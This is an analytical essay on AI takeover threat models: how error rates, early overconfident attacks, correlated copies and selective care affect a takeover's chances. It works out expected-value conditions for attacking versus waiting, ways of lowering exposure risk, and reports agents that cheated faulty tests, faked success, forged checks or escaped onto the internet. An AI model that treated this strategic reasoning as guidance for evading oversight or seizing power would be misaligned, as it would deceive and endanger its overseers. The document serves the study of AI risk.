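A takeover plan might also have a limited number of critical steps. Suppose any mistake is fatal at 20 steps and harmless at the rest. With a 1% error rate at each step, the plan survives with probability 0.82, whether it has 1,000 steps or 10,000. If instead 2% of all mistakes were fatal, that probability would fall from 0.82 to 0.14 as the plan grew from 1,000 steps to 10,000. But critical steps may be harder than the rest. If the AI's error rate at those 20 steps is 10%, the probability of survival is only 0.12 at either length.

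It is unclear whether either pattern holds for takeovers. Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has measured all the quantities in their formula on a single benchmark, even for text. Chen and colleagues, who surveyed 1,547 papers on long tasks, leave open whether any general theory can predict how reliably agents complete them.

An AI might also reduce the share of its mistakes that are fatal by learning where the dangers are. MoReFree, one of the programs that Shaik and Venkataraman tested, plans with a model of its surroundings that it learns from experience. In a task where a strong force could trap it permanently, it eventually learned to build up enough speed to cross the danger zone. Its finished policy never got trapped, but the program did get trapped while it was learning. An AI attempting a takeover could not learn from its own fatal mistakes in this way, though it might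 practise in simulations or learn from the failures of others.

### If there is no second route

Calling a mistake recoverable implies that the AI can repeat the step or do something else that serves the same purpose. If it can do neither, the plan can continue indefinitely without progress. The formula gives the chance that nothing has ended the plan, which can be much higher than the chance that the plan succeeds.

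The banking tests in Witkin's list are a reason to take this seriously, because the model seemed to fail some tasks every time. Suppose a takeover plan has five necessary steps with no substitutes, and each has an independent 20% chance of being beyond the AI. Its chance of being able to do all five is 0.33. Even with a fatal share of 1%, its overall chance of success would be about 0.30, although none of its failed attempts need be irreversible or revealing. The reliability objection would still have force, but the problem would be a lack of ability, which we could not detect by counting mistakes.

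Spare routes, by contrast, make a plan more likely to survive. The plan with ten expected mistakes, 10% of them fatal, survives with probability 0.37. If it could absorb one otherwise fatal loss, that probability would rise to 0.74, and if it could absorb two, to 0.92. IEC 61508 makes a similar allowance through hardware fault tolerance, the number of dangerous failures a subsystem can suffer and still work.

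Spares help this much only if they fail separately. Lundteigen and Rausand note that in systems with backups, a single cause that disables several parts at once is often a bigger threat than individual failures. Three accounts with the same cloud provider might protect an AI against a lost password, but a revealing mistake in one could lead the provider to close all three.

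## The view that revealing mistakes would come early

The survival formula covers a single AI carrying out a single plan. But if many AI systems want power, one of them could alert people to the danger from all the others, and the one most likely to do so is one that badly misjudges its chances. On this view, the few mistakes that matter are likely to happen, and they would come early, from AIs too weak or too overconfident to win.

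### A thousand AIs with the same plan

titotal named the argument after Leeroy Jenkins, a player in a well-known video from the game World of Warcraft. While his team is still planning its attack, he charges in alone and gets everyone killed. An AI that attacks too soon could likewise ruin the plans of more capable AIs.

titotal's model starts with 1,000 AIs that all secretly want to take over. Each estimates how many years of preparation it needs to reach some target, such as an 80% chance of winning. It prepares for that long and then attacks. The right answer is 10 years. The estimates are normally distributed with an average of 10 years and a standard deviation of 2, so the AIs are right on average and about two-thirds of them are within two years of the truth. Yet when titotal ran the model many times, the first attack typically came after about 3.8 years, and it never came close to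 year 10.

The AIs do better when there are fewer of them. With 10, the most common time of the first attack rose to 7.5 years, but the first attack was still almost never late enough. With only 3, it had a decent chance of being on time, which titotal judged about equal to its chance of being four or more years early. The exact chances are 12.5% and about 7%, so three AIs would do slightly better than titotal thought.

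In a second version, developers release AIs one after another over five years. Over that period, the preparation an AI really needs falls from 10 years to 1, and the standard deviation of the estimates falls from 3 years to 1. Early AIs are therefore weaker and worse at judging their chances, and they get a head start. Over 10,000 runs, the median first attack came after 1.7 years, from an AI that needed 7.6 more years of preparation.

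titotal did find a version in which the first attack comes on time. Releases are spread over 50 years, the preparation needed falls from 100 years to 1, and the standard deviation falls from 10 years to 0.1. An early AI whose estimate is three standard deviations too low would then attack in year 70. By that time it is too late, because the last AIs are ready in year 51. But if the earliest AIs need only 70 years, the same error leads to an attack in year 40, and the first attack is premature again. The AIs do well only if their abilities improve quickly and the early ones aren't too far wrong.

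### Why the earliest estimate matters

If F(t) is the chance that one AI attacks before year t, the chance that none of n independent AIs has attacked by then is (1 − F(t))^n. This is the p^N formula again, with AIs in place of steps. Only about one AI in a thousand would underestimate the time it needs by 6.2 years or more, but among 1,000 AIs, at least one usually would.

Averaging many estimates cancels out their errors, but taking the lowest one selects for error, and the more estimates there are, the less accurate the lowest is likely to be. Similarly, the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

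The model predicts when the first attack comes, but not whether it fails. An AI that attacks after 9 of the 10 years might have a 75% or a 5% chance of winning, depending on how much the last year of preparation matters. An attack after 3.8 years probably fails. But with only three AIs, the median first attack comes after 8.4 years, and it would be rash to count on that attack failing. Even an AI that waits exactly long enough to reach its target has a 20% chance of losing if that target is an 80% chance of winning.

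### Errors that copies share

The model also assumes that the AIs' errors are independent. That is doubtful, because companies run many copies of the same few AIs, and copies given the same information will tend to misjudge it in the same way.

Different companies' models may make similar errors too. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro forecast 568 questions whose outcomes were already known. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 between typical human forecasters. Spiro concludes that the three models are in effect one forecaster with some noise added.

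But Spiro's figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because both models' errors include the same outcome. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, which is 0 or 1. Two forecasters who each picked probabilities at random between 0 and 1 would have an error correlation of 0.75 on questions that turn out "yes" half the time.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) avoids this problem by counting how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. Models chose the same wrong answer more often if they shared a developer or base architecture, and if they were individually more accurate. AIs' errors may therefore become less independent as AIs improve.

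Suppose that each AI's error in titotal's first model has a part that all the AIs share and a part of its own, and that the error's standard deviation stays at 2 years.

| AIs | Median time of first attack | Chance that it is not premature |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000, independent errors | 3.6 years | Almost zero |
| 10, independent errors | 7.0 years | 0.1% |
| 3, independent errors | 8.4 years | 12.5% |
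| 1,000, error correlation 0.9 | 8.0 years | 14% |
| 1,000, error correlation 0.99 | 9.4 years | 37% |

If the AIs' errors have a correlation of 0.9, the first of 1,000 AIs attacks about as early as the first of four independent ones would. For near-identical copies, mostly luck determines whether the shared error makes them all attack too early or wait too long.

### Whether AIs overestimate themselves

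If AIs generally overestimated their own abilities, it would not be a matter of luck that revealing mistakes came early. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 short programming tasks before they tried. Every model was overconfident. Most could predict to some extent which tasks they would fail, but newer and larger models were generally no better at this, although Claude models did improve.

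In a second experiment, each model received nine offers of work, one at a time. It earned $1 if it accepted and succeeded, and lost $1 if it accepted and failed. Barkan and colleagues chose the tasks so that the model could do about half of them. After seeing themselves fail, several models, notably the Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5, turned down more work and earned more, but all of them remained overconfident. Their decisions were roughly rational given their estimates of their chances of success, but those estimates were too high.

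If shared overconfidence took two years off every estimate in titotal's model, even 1,000 identical copies would attack in year 8. So the argument that mistakes would come early doesn't require independent errors, as long as the AIs are all overconfident. However, these experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, and judging whether you can write a short program is very different from judging whether you can defeat humanity. In the reliability tests on GAIA and τ-bench, newer models' stated confidence was also closer to their real success rate.

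In the LessWrong discussion thread *homogeneity vs heterogeneity in ai takeoff scenarios*, one participant distinguishes the abilities to take over the world, to deceive people, and to know whether a takeover would work. The participant argues that all three could improve gradually, but that if the last two came first, AIs would not attempt a takeover until they were likely to win, and the first attempt would succeed. Another participant replies that AIs might use deception for smaller prizes before then, such as tricking a chief executive into handing over a company's money. People would notice the missing money even if the AI had judged its chances of success perfectly.

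The thread also covers what would happen if most deployed AIs were alike. AIs with the same goals could agree to wait and then all act at once, which would be harder to bungle. They would also have less reason to rush, because any AI that replaced them would probably want the same things. That removes one of titotal's main reasons for expecting early attacks. But similar AIs need not want the same things, and a critic in the thread points out that even identical systems can come into conflict if each wants something for itself.

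### How cheating spreads between agents

AIs can also influence one another directly. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to get past the test. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed, or stop and report the problem.

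When agents worked alone, 7% cheated, compared with 33% of agents in teams in the first round, before seeing any teammate's work. Vaid found that most of this gap came from one line in the teams' instructions, which told agents that a program would be accepted if it passed the tests they could see. When lone agents received that line, 30 of 68 cheated. Many copies of a model can therefore start misbehaving at the same time without contact, because they have all read the same instructions.

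Seeing a teammate cheat had a much larger effect. Once the team's shared record contained an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats reduced the spread but did not stop it. When an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them also cheated.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. In networks where honest agents kept quiet, the share of cheats rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Across all the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

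With this kind of contagion, people may see dozens of incidents within a few hours instead of one, though the chance that some agent misbehaves first stays the same. titotal expects something similar among hostile AIs, since one failed attack might make the others strike before a crackdown. If so, a single rash AI could expose many others, including some that would otherwise have waited for years.

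The experiments don't show that takeover attempts would spread in this way. Getting past a faulty test is a small offence, and most of the agents ran on one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rules. Models also differed a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. A group that included such a model might find it hard to keep a conspiracy secret, though recognising and reporting a conspiracy is much harder than reporting a faulty test.

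### Fast growth, caution and feeble attempts

titotal accepts that the argument fails if AI goes from harmless to unbeatable almost at once, but thinks this very unlikely. The question is whether an overconfident early AI attacks before a much better one is ready. In the five-year version of the model, an early AI that is three standard deviations too optimistic attacks after about a year, while the last AIs are not ready until year six. For a well-prepared attack to come first, AIs that needed only weeks of preparation would have to appear within that first year.

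Such rapid progress is easier to imagine now than it was when titotal wrote in January 2024. In *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs*, rahulxyz (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote in September that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer. But rapid progress also gives existing AIs a reason to hurry, because a rival with different goals might soon replace them.

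Extreme caution could also prevent early attacks. An AI might wait until it was 99.999% sure of winning, so that it would probably win even if it had been too optimistic. But titotal doubts that every AI would be so careful, and one exception would be enough for an early attack. In the first model, each of 1,000 independent AIs would have to add 6.4 years to its estimate for there to be an even chance that none attacked too early. During those extra years, people might discover the AIs or shut them down.

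Copies would need much less extra delay to be cautious. With an error correlation of 0.99, waiting about 0.6 years longer would be enough, and if one copy is cautious, the others probably are too. Some models already show a kind of caution. In Barkan and colleagues' experiment, Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half the work it was offered, although its estimates of its own chances of success had fallen much less. The weakest AIs and more capable ones may differ in whether they would deliberately wait.

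An early attack might also be too feeble to alarm anyone. The AI that is worst at judging its chances may well be bad at attacking too, and people might conclude that hostile AIs are nothing to worry about. In reply, titotal says this is a problem only if there are few such AIs. If attacks continued and grew stronger, people would eventually recognize the danger.

That reply works well if the errors are independent. In the first model, out of 1,000 AIs that each need 10 years, about one would have attacked by the end of year 4, six by the end of year 5 and 23 by the end of year 6. People would have several years of growing evidence. But with a correlation of 0.99, almost all the AIs would attack within about a year of one another. There would be no long series of minor scares, and the first attack might come only months before hundreds of others.

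The number of early attacks also depends on how many AIs are hostile. titotal argues that this is partly reassuring, because there would be many early attacks if nearly all AIs turned hostile, and many other AIs could help people defend themselves if very few did. The argument is weakest if a few hostile AIs are much more capable than the rest.

There could be early warnings even without hostile AIs. titotal expects people to misuse AI for lesser goals, such as seizing a company or a small country, well before anyone could use it to conquer the world. A well-meaning AI might also cause a disaster by accident. For example, a military drone might mistake paintball players for enemy soldiers. These events might make people more careful with AI in general, but they would be poor evidence that any AI was planning a takeover.

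### When one agent can expose the rest

Many agents might share a single plan instead of each having its own, and then one agent's revealing mistake could expose the whole group. If 1,000 agents each have a 99.9% chance of getting through the plan without such a mistake, and their mistakes are independent, the group stays hidden with probability 0.999^1,000, or about 0.37. For the group to have at least an even chance of staying hidden, each agent's chance of exposing it would have to be about 0.07% or lower.

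| Agents, each 99.9% safe | Chance that the group stays hidden |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 0.00005 |

Grimes (2016) applied the same reasoning to human conspiracies in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*. If each of N members independently has a probability p of leaking the secret in a year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Grimes estimated p from three real scandals, including the US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme, and concluded that conspiracies with 1,000 or more members quickly become untenable.

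That conclusion depends heavily on which estimate of p is right. The PRISM case gives about 4 in a million per person per year, and an FBI forensics scandal gives about 60 times that. In Grimes's model, a conspiracy of 1,000 people would have a 50% chance of being exposed within about 170 years at the lower rate and within about 3 years at the higher one. Grimes tried to make the estimates favourable to conspirators by counting everyone who might have known. But all three secrets in the sample came out, and a sample that leaves out the secrets people kept will tend to overstate how often secrets leak.

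AI agents may also differ from human conspirators. Anyone who knows about a human conspiracy might reveal it, even if they do no work for it, but an AI agent might give itself away only when it acts. If so, 1,000 agents doing one task each would be no more likely to expose the plan than one agent doing all 1,000 tasks. Dividing the work would add risk only if it led to more messages between agents, more duplicated effort or more agents that might report the plan.

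The figure of 0.37 is also too low if the agents tend to make the same mistakes in the same situations. If all 1,000 always slipped or stayed hidden together, the group would stay hidden with probability 0.999, the same as a single agent. Exposing one agent also need not expose the others. If each time people caught one agent they had only a 10% chance of finding the rest, the group would stay hidden with probability 0.90. The early-warning argument is therefore strongest when the agents are varied and easy to trace to one another.

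### Dangerous steps in hopeless plans

In titotal's model, an AI attacks too early because it misjudges how much preparation it needs. *Misguided power-seeking* (Taylor, 2026) describes an AI that might never make a sensible estimate. Most takeover scenarios assume that an AI seeks power to achieve some other goal, and that it has at least a plausible chance of success. Taylor argues that training could instead make an AI tend to seek power for its own sake.

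This might happen through the characters that models learn to play. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that language models learn to simulate many characters from their training text, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the assistant. If that character were power-hungry, the AI might seek power whether or not doing so made sense. Taylor thinks that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success at tasks, could have a similar effect.

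Taylor considers an AI that has both this tendency and uneven abilities. It may be excellent at tasks whose results are easy to check, such as hacking, but poor at judging whether a particular hack would help with a larger plan. It could then succeed at dangerous steps in a plan that had no real chance of working. Taylor expects this danger to arrive earlier than the danger from AIs that seek power rationally, because the AI needs only the skill to do damage.

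Counting failed steps would not help predict this kind of mistake, because the error is attempting the plan at all, and the AI might carry out every step correctly. The attempt would probably reveal the AI, consistent with the early-warning view, but it could also do great harm. For example, the AI might shut down a country's hospitals in a hopeless bid for power.

AI agents have already done part of what Taylor describes. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) say in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that agents at OpenAI got out onto the internet in the spring of 2026 and were hacking other companies by July. They say the agents coordinated to cheat on tasks and to gain resources and internet access, which falls far short of trying to rule people. Steckler doubts that such incidents are precursors of a military takeover and would rather focus on the harm poorly controlled AI could do without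 one, partly because many of the same precautions would help against both.

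## The view that a capable AI would wait and take care where it matters

An AI with better judgment than the one Taylor describes would not attempt hopeless plans. It might behave well for as long as people could stop it, and take special care over the few steps where a mistake would make the takeover fail. If so, its average error rate would be a poor predictor of whether it would succeed.

Suppose the earlier plan, in which mistakes are fatal only at 20 critical steps, has 1,000 steps in all. An AI that gets 10% of steps wrong can cut that to 1% by checking them, but checking every step would take too long. Checking only the critical steps raises its chance of survival from 0.12 to 0.82, although its average error rate falls only from 10% to 9.8%.

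### From the treacherous turn to the first critical try

The best-known account of a waiting AI is the treacherous turn, which Bostrom described in *Superintelligence*. The AI cooperates while it is weak, because people would otherwise switch it off or retrain it, and attacks without warning once it is strong enough to win. Its earlier good behaviour proves little, since a friendly AI would have behaved the same way. Bostrom imagines a period in which early AIs cause accidents, such as a driverless truck crashing into oncoming traffic, and people notice that smarter systems cause fewer. They conclude that smarter AI is safer, and they see no evidence against this until the AI turns on them.

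Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), considered the same situation from the developers' side. In a 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster, he argued that developers must get things right on the "first critical try", because they can experiment on weak systems and survive the failures, but the first such failure with a powerful enough system would kill everyone. He restated the argument in 2026 in *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*.

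Critics of the 2022 version, including the AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Sam Marks, objected that it played down how much people can learn from earlier failures. Marks suggested that AIs may try to deceive people before they are good at it. Yudkowsky's defenders reply that people will certainly learn something, but perhaps not enough. France, for example, learned from the First World War and built the Maginot Line, but had no chance to build another defence after the line failed in 1940.

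MIRI argues in *The Problem*, which sets out its current position, that a superintelligence would certainly find the strategy "Lay low and act nice until you have an opportunity to seize power", because it is obvious enough for fairly unintelligent humans to think of. In its view, such an AI would make itself indispensable or undetectable until it could strike decisively.

MIRI also argues that an AI could reduce its mistakes by planning carefully. Software developers at Google can test several designs a day, so they can tolerate failures. Space probe designers can't, so they plan carefully and run cheap simulations first. For an AI that thinks thousands of times faster than people, every physical test would be slow, and it would have time to plan everything as carefully as engineers plan a space probe.

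But space probes fail too. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post discusses Mars Observer, a NASA craft lost in 1993, in which vapour built up for 11 months with no sensor to detect it. More time to think helps a planner with problems it knows to look for, and simulations contain only what somebody put into them.

### A first try for both sides

The same discussion contains an objection to reading too much into the first critical try, which is that having only one chance doesn't by itself make people likely to lose. In a war, the attacker and the defender both get one shot. Germany's plan for getting past the Maginot Line was as much of a gamble as the line itself, and it worked.

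An AI that openly bids for power is in a similar position, because it could not fully rehearse and would probably lose everything if it failed. MIRI argues that people can't learn whether someone would abuse power by giving them power in a board game and watching what they do. In the same way, the AI might defeat simulated governments a thousand times and still not know how real armies, companies and rival AIs would react.

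Partial rehearsal can be enough, though. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) points out that humans sometimes get complicated things right the first time, such as the moon landing, by working first in similar settings with lower stakes. An AI could rehearse parts of its plan in the same way, for instance by practising persuasion in ordinary conversations. But practising on real people can expose the AI, and the parts of the plan that are safest to rehearse are probably the least important.

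How far the symmetry goes depends on when the AI attacks. Carlsmith ties humanity's first critical try to the first moment when AIs have a decisive strategic advantage. By then they would win if they tried, so attacking would carry little risk for them. An AI that attacked earlier would be taking a real risk.

A second asymmetry favours AIs as a group, because another AI may try later if one fails, while people cannot recover from losing once. Suppose ten AIs attack in turn, each with a 10% chance of success. If people learn nothing from the failures, they survive all ten attacks with probability 0.35. If they learn enough from each failure to halve the next attack's chance of success, they survive with probability 0.81. People's chances therefore depend heavily on whether they can catch AIs attempting a takeover and learn from it, as Carlsmith observes they can.

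A single AI might also avoid relying on one plan. MIRI expects that a superintelligence could attempt many approaches at once and would need only one to work. But preparing more plans creates more chances of exposure. Suppose each plan has a 20% chance of working, and preparing it carries a 10% chance of a discovery that exposes them all. One plan then gives the AI an overall chance of 18%, five give it 40%, and ten give it only 31%. Past five, the extra risk of discovery outweighs the extra chance of success.

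### Whether to act or wait

In *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (2025), Carlsmith distinguishes easy power-seeking, which is very likely to succeed, from non-easy power-seeking, which has a real chance of success but could well fail. He compares the second kind to robbing a local drug store. You might well get away with it, but the difficulty still affects whether it's worth trying.

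An AI that could take over easily can practically ignore what would happen if it failed. It also probably has many routes to choose from, so if it is reluctant to lie or kill, it may find one that requires neither. Even a slight preference for having taken over would then be enough for it to try. Carlsmith thinks much of the classic writing on AI risk implicitly assumes this case. When success is uncertain, the AI's choice depends on how its best attempt at power compares with its best alternative, given how much it wants power, how much it minds what it would have to do to get it, and how bad failure would be.

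A simplified version of that comparison needs four numbers. Let p be the chance of success, V the value the AI places on winning, C the cost of getting caught, and W the value of continuing to behave. Acting is worthwhile if

pV − (1 − p)C > W,

which means that p must be greater than (W + C)/(V + C). With V set at 100 and C at 20, the required chance of success varies a great deal with the AI's prospects if it does nothing.

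| Value of doing nothing (W) | Chance of success needed | Risk of failure the AI can accept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 83% |
| 10 | 25% | 75% |
| 50 | 58% | 42% |
| 90 | 92% | 8% |

Even an AI with perfect judgment might make a very risky attempt if its prospects were bad enough. If its developers were about to delete it anyway, getting caught might leave it no worse off, and in that case any chance of success would be worth taking. An AI would be careful and patient, as in the treacherous turn, only if it expected to do well by waiting.

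Waiting is valuable partly because the AI could attack later from a stronger position. Suppose it has a 50% chance of winning now and would have a 90% chance in a year, and it values winning at 100 and losing at −20. Attacking now has an expected value of 40. Attacking in a year has an expected value of 88, but only if the AI is still running by then with the same goals. If it values being replaced by a newer model at 0, waiting is better only when its chance of lasting the year is above 45%. Developers replace their best models far more often than once a year, though a newer model with the same goals might carry on the plan.

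The calculation also assumes that every failure exposes the AI, which is too strict. Carlsmith gives the example of an employee who considers hacking her company's payment system for $10 million. She might get caught, but she might also fail without anyone knowing, which would leave her roughly where she started. For an AI, a failure that nobody notices is a recoverable mistake.

Suppose that each attempt succeeds 10% of the time, exposes the AI 5% of the time and otherwise changes nothing. An AI that can keep trying has a 67% chance (10/15) of winning before anyone catches it, which is above the 58% it needs when W is 50. If extra care halved the risk of exposure, its chance of winning would rise to 80%, even though each attempt would be no more likely to succeed. This is the best reply to Witkin that supporters of the view can give, because a benchmark would show only that the AI fails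 nine times in ten.

### Knowing which steps are critical

An AI can take care selectively only if it knows where care is needed. In the plan with 20 critical steps, overlooking a few of them greatly reduces the chance of success.

| Critical steps the AI recognises and checks | Chance that the plan survives |
|---|---|
| All 20 | 0.82 |
| 15 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 0.32 |
| None | 0.12 |

The AI could guard against this by checking 200 steps to be reasonably sure of including the right 20, which would take only extra time. But this doesn't work for steps that look routine, and whether a step is revealing often depends on things the AI can't see, such as who will read a log or what happened in the office last week. It could test what people notice, but someone might detect the tests.

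Knowing about a danger in general may not be enough to avoid it either. According to a commenter on Yudkowsky's post, at least two people had worked out how a reactor like Chernobyl's could explode in the conditions that led to the disaster. The manuals strictly forbade operators from getting close to those conditions, but the control system didn't display the key value, which a computer in a separate building had to calculate. An AI could likewise know which kinds of mistake would expose it and still not know that it was about to make one.

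Current models are not very good at judging what matters. In Epoch AI's November tests on its own work, Hong found that models struggled to pick out the key findings in research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an October error that would be a more serious problem for an AI planning a takeover. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs could not return any answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. An AI that mistakes its own errors for facts about the world might probe a company's defences with a broken tool, detect no alarm, and conclude that nobody was watching.

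### Judging its own competence

An AI also has to know how likely it is to get a critical step right. The blogger juggins argued in January 2025 that this is hard. One reason to agree is that calibration usually comes from feedback, and an AI that has never attempted a takeover has had no feedback on that task. Its record at coding or bookkeeping may be a poor guide to how it would do against people trying to stop it. The overconfident models in Barkan and colleagues' experiments did learn to turn down work after failing at it, but an AI would not get many chances to learn from having a takeover attempt exposed.

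The Epoch results also suggest that models lack the care this view expects. Hong found that models relied on their first attempts and preferred their own output to better work by humans. An AI that thinks its first attempt is good enough won't see the need for a second, even when the stakes are high.

These were office tasks, though, and a model does not get shut down for a poor research plan. The same model might check its work much more thoroughly if it had a strong reason to. It might even do badly on purpose, since MIRI expects a superintelligence to hide its full abilities. But a token budget that ruins a fifth of an experiment looks much more like an ordinary mistake than concealment. And if every poor result could be deliberate, no test could be evidence against the view.

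More seriously, checking doesn't catch every kind of error. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, writes that the remaining weaknesses of the best models are no longer a matter of simple errors or made-up facts, which makes them harder to describe. A second look catches simple errors, but a misjudgment can survive any number of checks because the AI reviews its work with the same faulty judgment. Suppose that checking catches nine in ten simple errors but no misjudgments, and that half the AI's errors are misjudgments. Its error rate at the critical steps then falls from 10% to 5.5% instead of 1%, and its plan survives with probability 0.32 instead of 0.82.

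An AI could ask a different model for a second opinion. That would help if the two had different blind spots, but it would also mean telling another AI about the plan.

### Having the time

An AI would have reason to wait for a chance to take power only if its goals extended far enough into the future for power to be useful. Carlsmith notes that an AI with ten minutes to finish a coding task may not have time to seize extra computers, even if they would help. Many tasks people want AIs to do are short, and he sees no strong commercial reason to build AIs whose goals have no time limit, though training might produce some by accident.

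The AI must also stick to its plan. Carlsmith compares failing to do so with resolving to go to the gym every day and then not going. The AI would have to hide its intentions in every conversation and every copy, through retraining that may change what it wants. If it has a 1% chance of giving itself away each month, its chance of getting through two years undetected is about 79%.

An AI that waits for a better chance to take over may get a worse one, because its opponents improve in the meantime. Carlsmith doubts that the first superintelligence would arrive in today's world. Slightly weaker AIs would already have spent time strengthening computer security and testing the systems that monitor the superintelligence, and competing companies would have powerful AIs of their own. He still thinks it disturbingly plausible that the first superintelligence would have a decisive strategic advantage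 if progress were extremely fast, because there would be less time to prepare.

### What better models would change

Models are improving at tasks where a fatal mistake is possible. Epoch AI tests them on Slay the Spire, a strategy game in which dying ends the run. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that within six months the best models went from struggling to beat the game to winning over 90% of runs at base difficulty. To win, a model must avoid fatal mistakes through a long series of choices, which is roughly what the selective-care argument requires. But the game has fixed rules and shows the player's remaining health, while an AI attempting a takeover would have no equivalent display of how suspicious people had become.

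Judgment also seems to be improving. In October, the leading models met 65% of the standards that Hong and colleagues would apply to an employee's work. In November, Hong gave Claude Fable 5.2 an average of about 82%, still short of the full standard. Particular skills can also improve suddenly. Hong and colleagues dropped one chart-making task from their tests because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. If the skills needed for a plan's critical steps became good enough early, an AI could become dangerous while still failing at most office work.

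Before that, AIs may go through a period of trying to deceive people and doing it badly. MIRI cites Anthropic's 2024 "Sleeper Agents" research, in which a model with secret instructions reasoned incompetently about when to lie to its evaluators. Marks sees such clumsy deception as a chance to study the problem while it is still safe. MIRI fears that people will see the clumsiness and decide there is nothing to worry about. Both could be right about the same incident, in which case the length of the clumsy period would matter a great deal. At the pace of the Slay the Spire results, it might last only months.

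## How often agents' mistakes are repaired, hidden or permanent

Nobody has measured what share of an AI's mistakes would end a takeover attempt. But several studies of agents doing ordinary work show how often they recover from their mistakes and how often they do irreversible damage.

The most detailed study is *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, which Salman Rahman and colleagues released in September 2026. They collected 2,518 agent runs. In 1,851 of them, agents did various jobs in a computer terminal, which the paper calls computer use. Agents fixed faults in real software in another 565 runs and analysed biological data in the remaining 102. Terminal runs averaged 33 steps, and the longest runs took 200. Most of the agents ran on models from 2025, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.

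Two people independently looked for the first mistake in each run, and a third settled their disagreements. They counted a step as a mistake only if it changed something, was wrong given what the agent knew at the time, and led away from a solution. Their agreement was 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on where it was, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. An agent "recovered" if it made a mistake and still completed the task.

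### Recovery after a first mistake

Agents recovered in 30.5% of the runs with an identifiable first mistake, and in 38.5% they never noticed it. These rates differed greatly between the two main kinds of work.

| | Software engineering | Computer use |
|---|---|---|
| Agent recovers from its first mistake | 72% | 19% |
| Next step is wrong after a correct step | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Next step is wrong after a wrong step | 40.4% | 58.1% |
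| Average number of wrong steps in a run with a mistake | 2.8 | 7.5 |

The software agents overlooked their first mistake in 76% of cases but usually completed the task anyway. Tests showed them when they had made an error and whether their repair had worked. The terminal agents usually realised that something was wrong but got much less feedback on whether a fix had worked. Within each kind of work, agents that noticed their mistake recovered about as often as agents that didn't. This fits research, highlighted in Chen and colleagues' survey of work on long tasks, which found that models do not reliably correct their own reasoning without outside information.

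If a mistake counts as fatal when the task is left unfinished, 28% of first mistakes were fatal in software engineering and 81% in computer use. A project with three such mistakes, each with the same independent chance of recovery, would succeed 37% of the time at the software engineering rate but only 0.7% of the time at the computer use rate.

Both figures overstate the fatal share of all mistakes, because the annotators ignored slips that did not lead away from a solution. Failing a benchmark task is also not a permanent loss, since many agents simply stopped and might have finished with more time or a hint. But the recovery rate leaves out another 588 failed runs, 43% of all failures, which went wrong gradually and in which nobody could identify a single decisive mistake.

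### How a recoverable mistake becomes fatal

Rahman and colleagues used AI models to sort the mistakes into new ones and consequences of earlier ones. New mistakes made up 58% of the total in the first third of a run and 39% in the last third. Faulty actions, such as invalid commands, were 45% of all mistakes but 24% of first mistakes. The first mistake in a run was more often bad reasoning or planning.

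An agent that gets seven steps wrong may therefore have only one underlying error to fix. Until it fixes that error, it keeps adding work that depends on it, and there may be no sign that anything is wrong. In about 84% of the failed software and terminal runs, the last step looked correct. Some agents faked success, for example by submitting a placeholder or forging a passing check. An AI that delegated part of a takeover plan to other agents could build on such a false report for weeks.

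Agents often ignore evidence that would have let them correct an error. In the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the error typically appeared about a fifth of the way through. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. One checking agent noted that some distances to gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response completely removed the error. Usually the agent tried a different action but kept the false belief that had caused the problem.

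That last result probably makes agents look worse at correcting their errors than they are, because the sample contained only failures. A run in which an agent fully corrected its error would probably have succeeded and been left out. An AI model also did all the annotation, and nobody has yet checked a subset by hand.

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) lengthened tasks involving websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots by inserting necessary steps or joining several tasks together. Over more than 3,100 runs, success held steady or declined gently at first as tasks got longer, then dropped sharply. Under Ord's half-life model, it would fall fastest at the start. The researchers blame early planning errors in particular, which can turn a repairable local mistake into the failure of the whole run. In one of their examples, an agent moving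 a database deletes the backup before it has finished copying the data. If the copying then fails, data that the backup could have restored is permanently lost.

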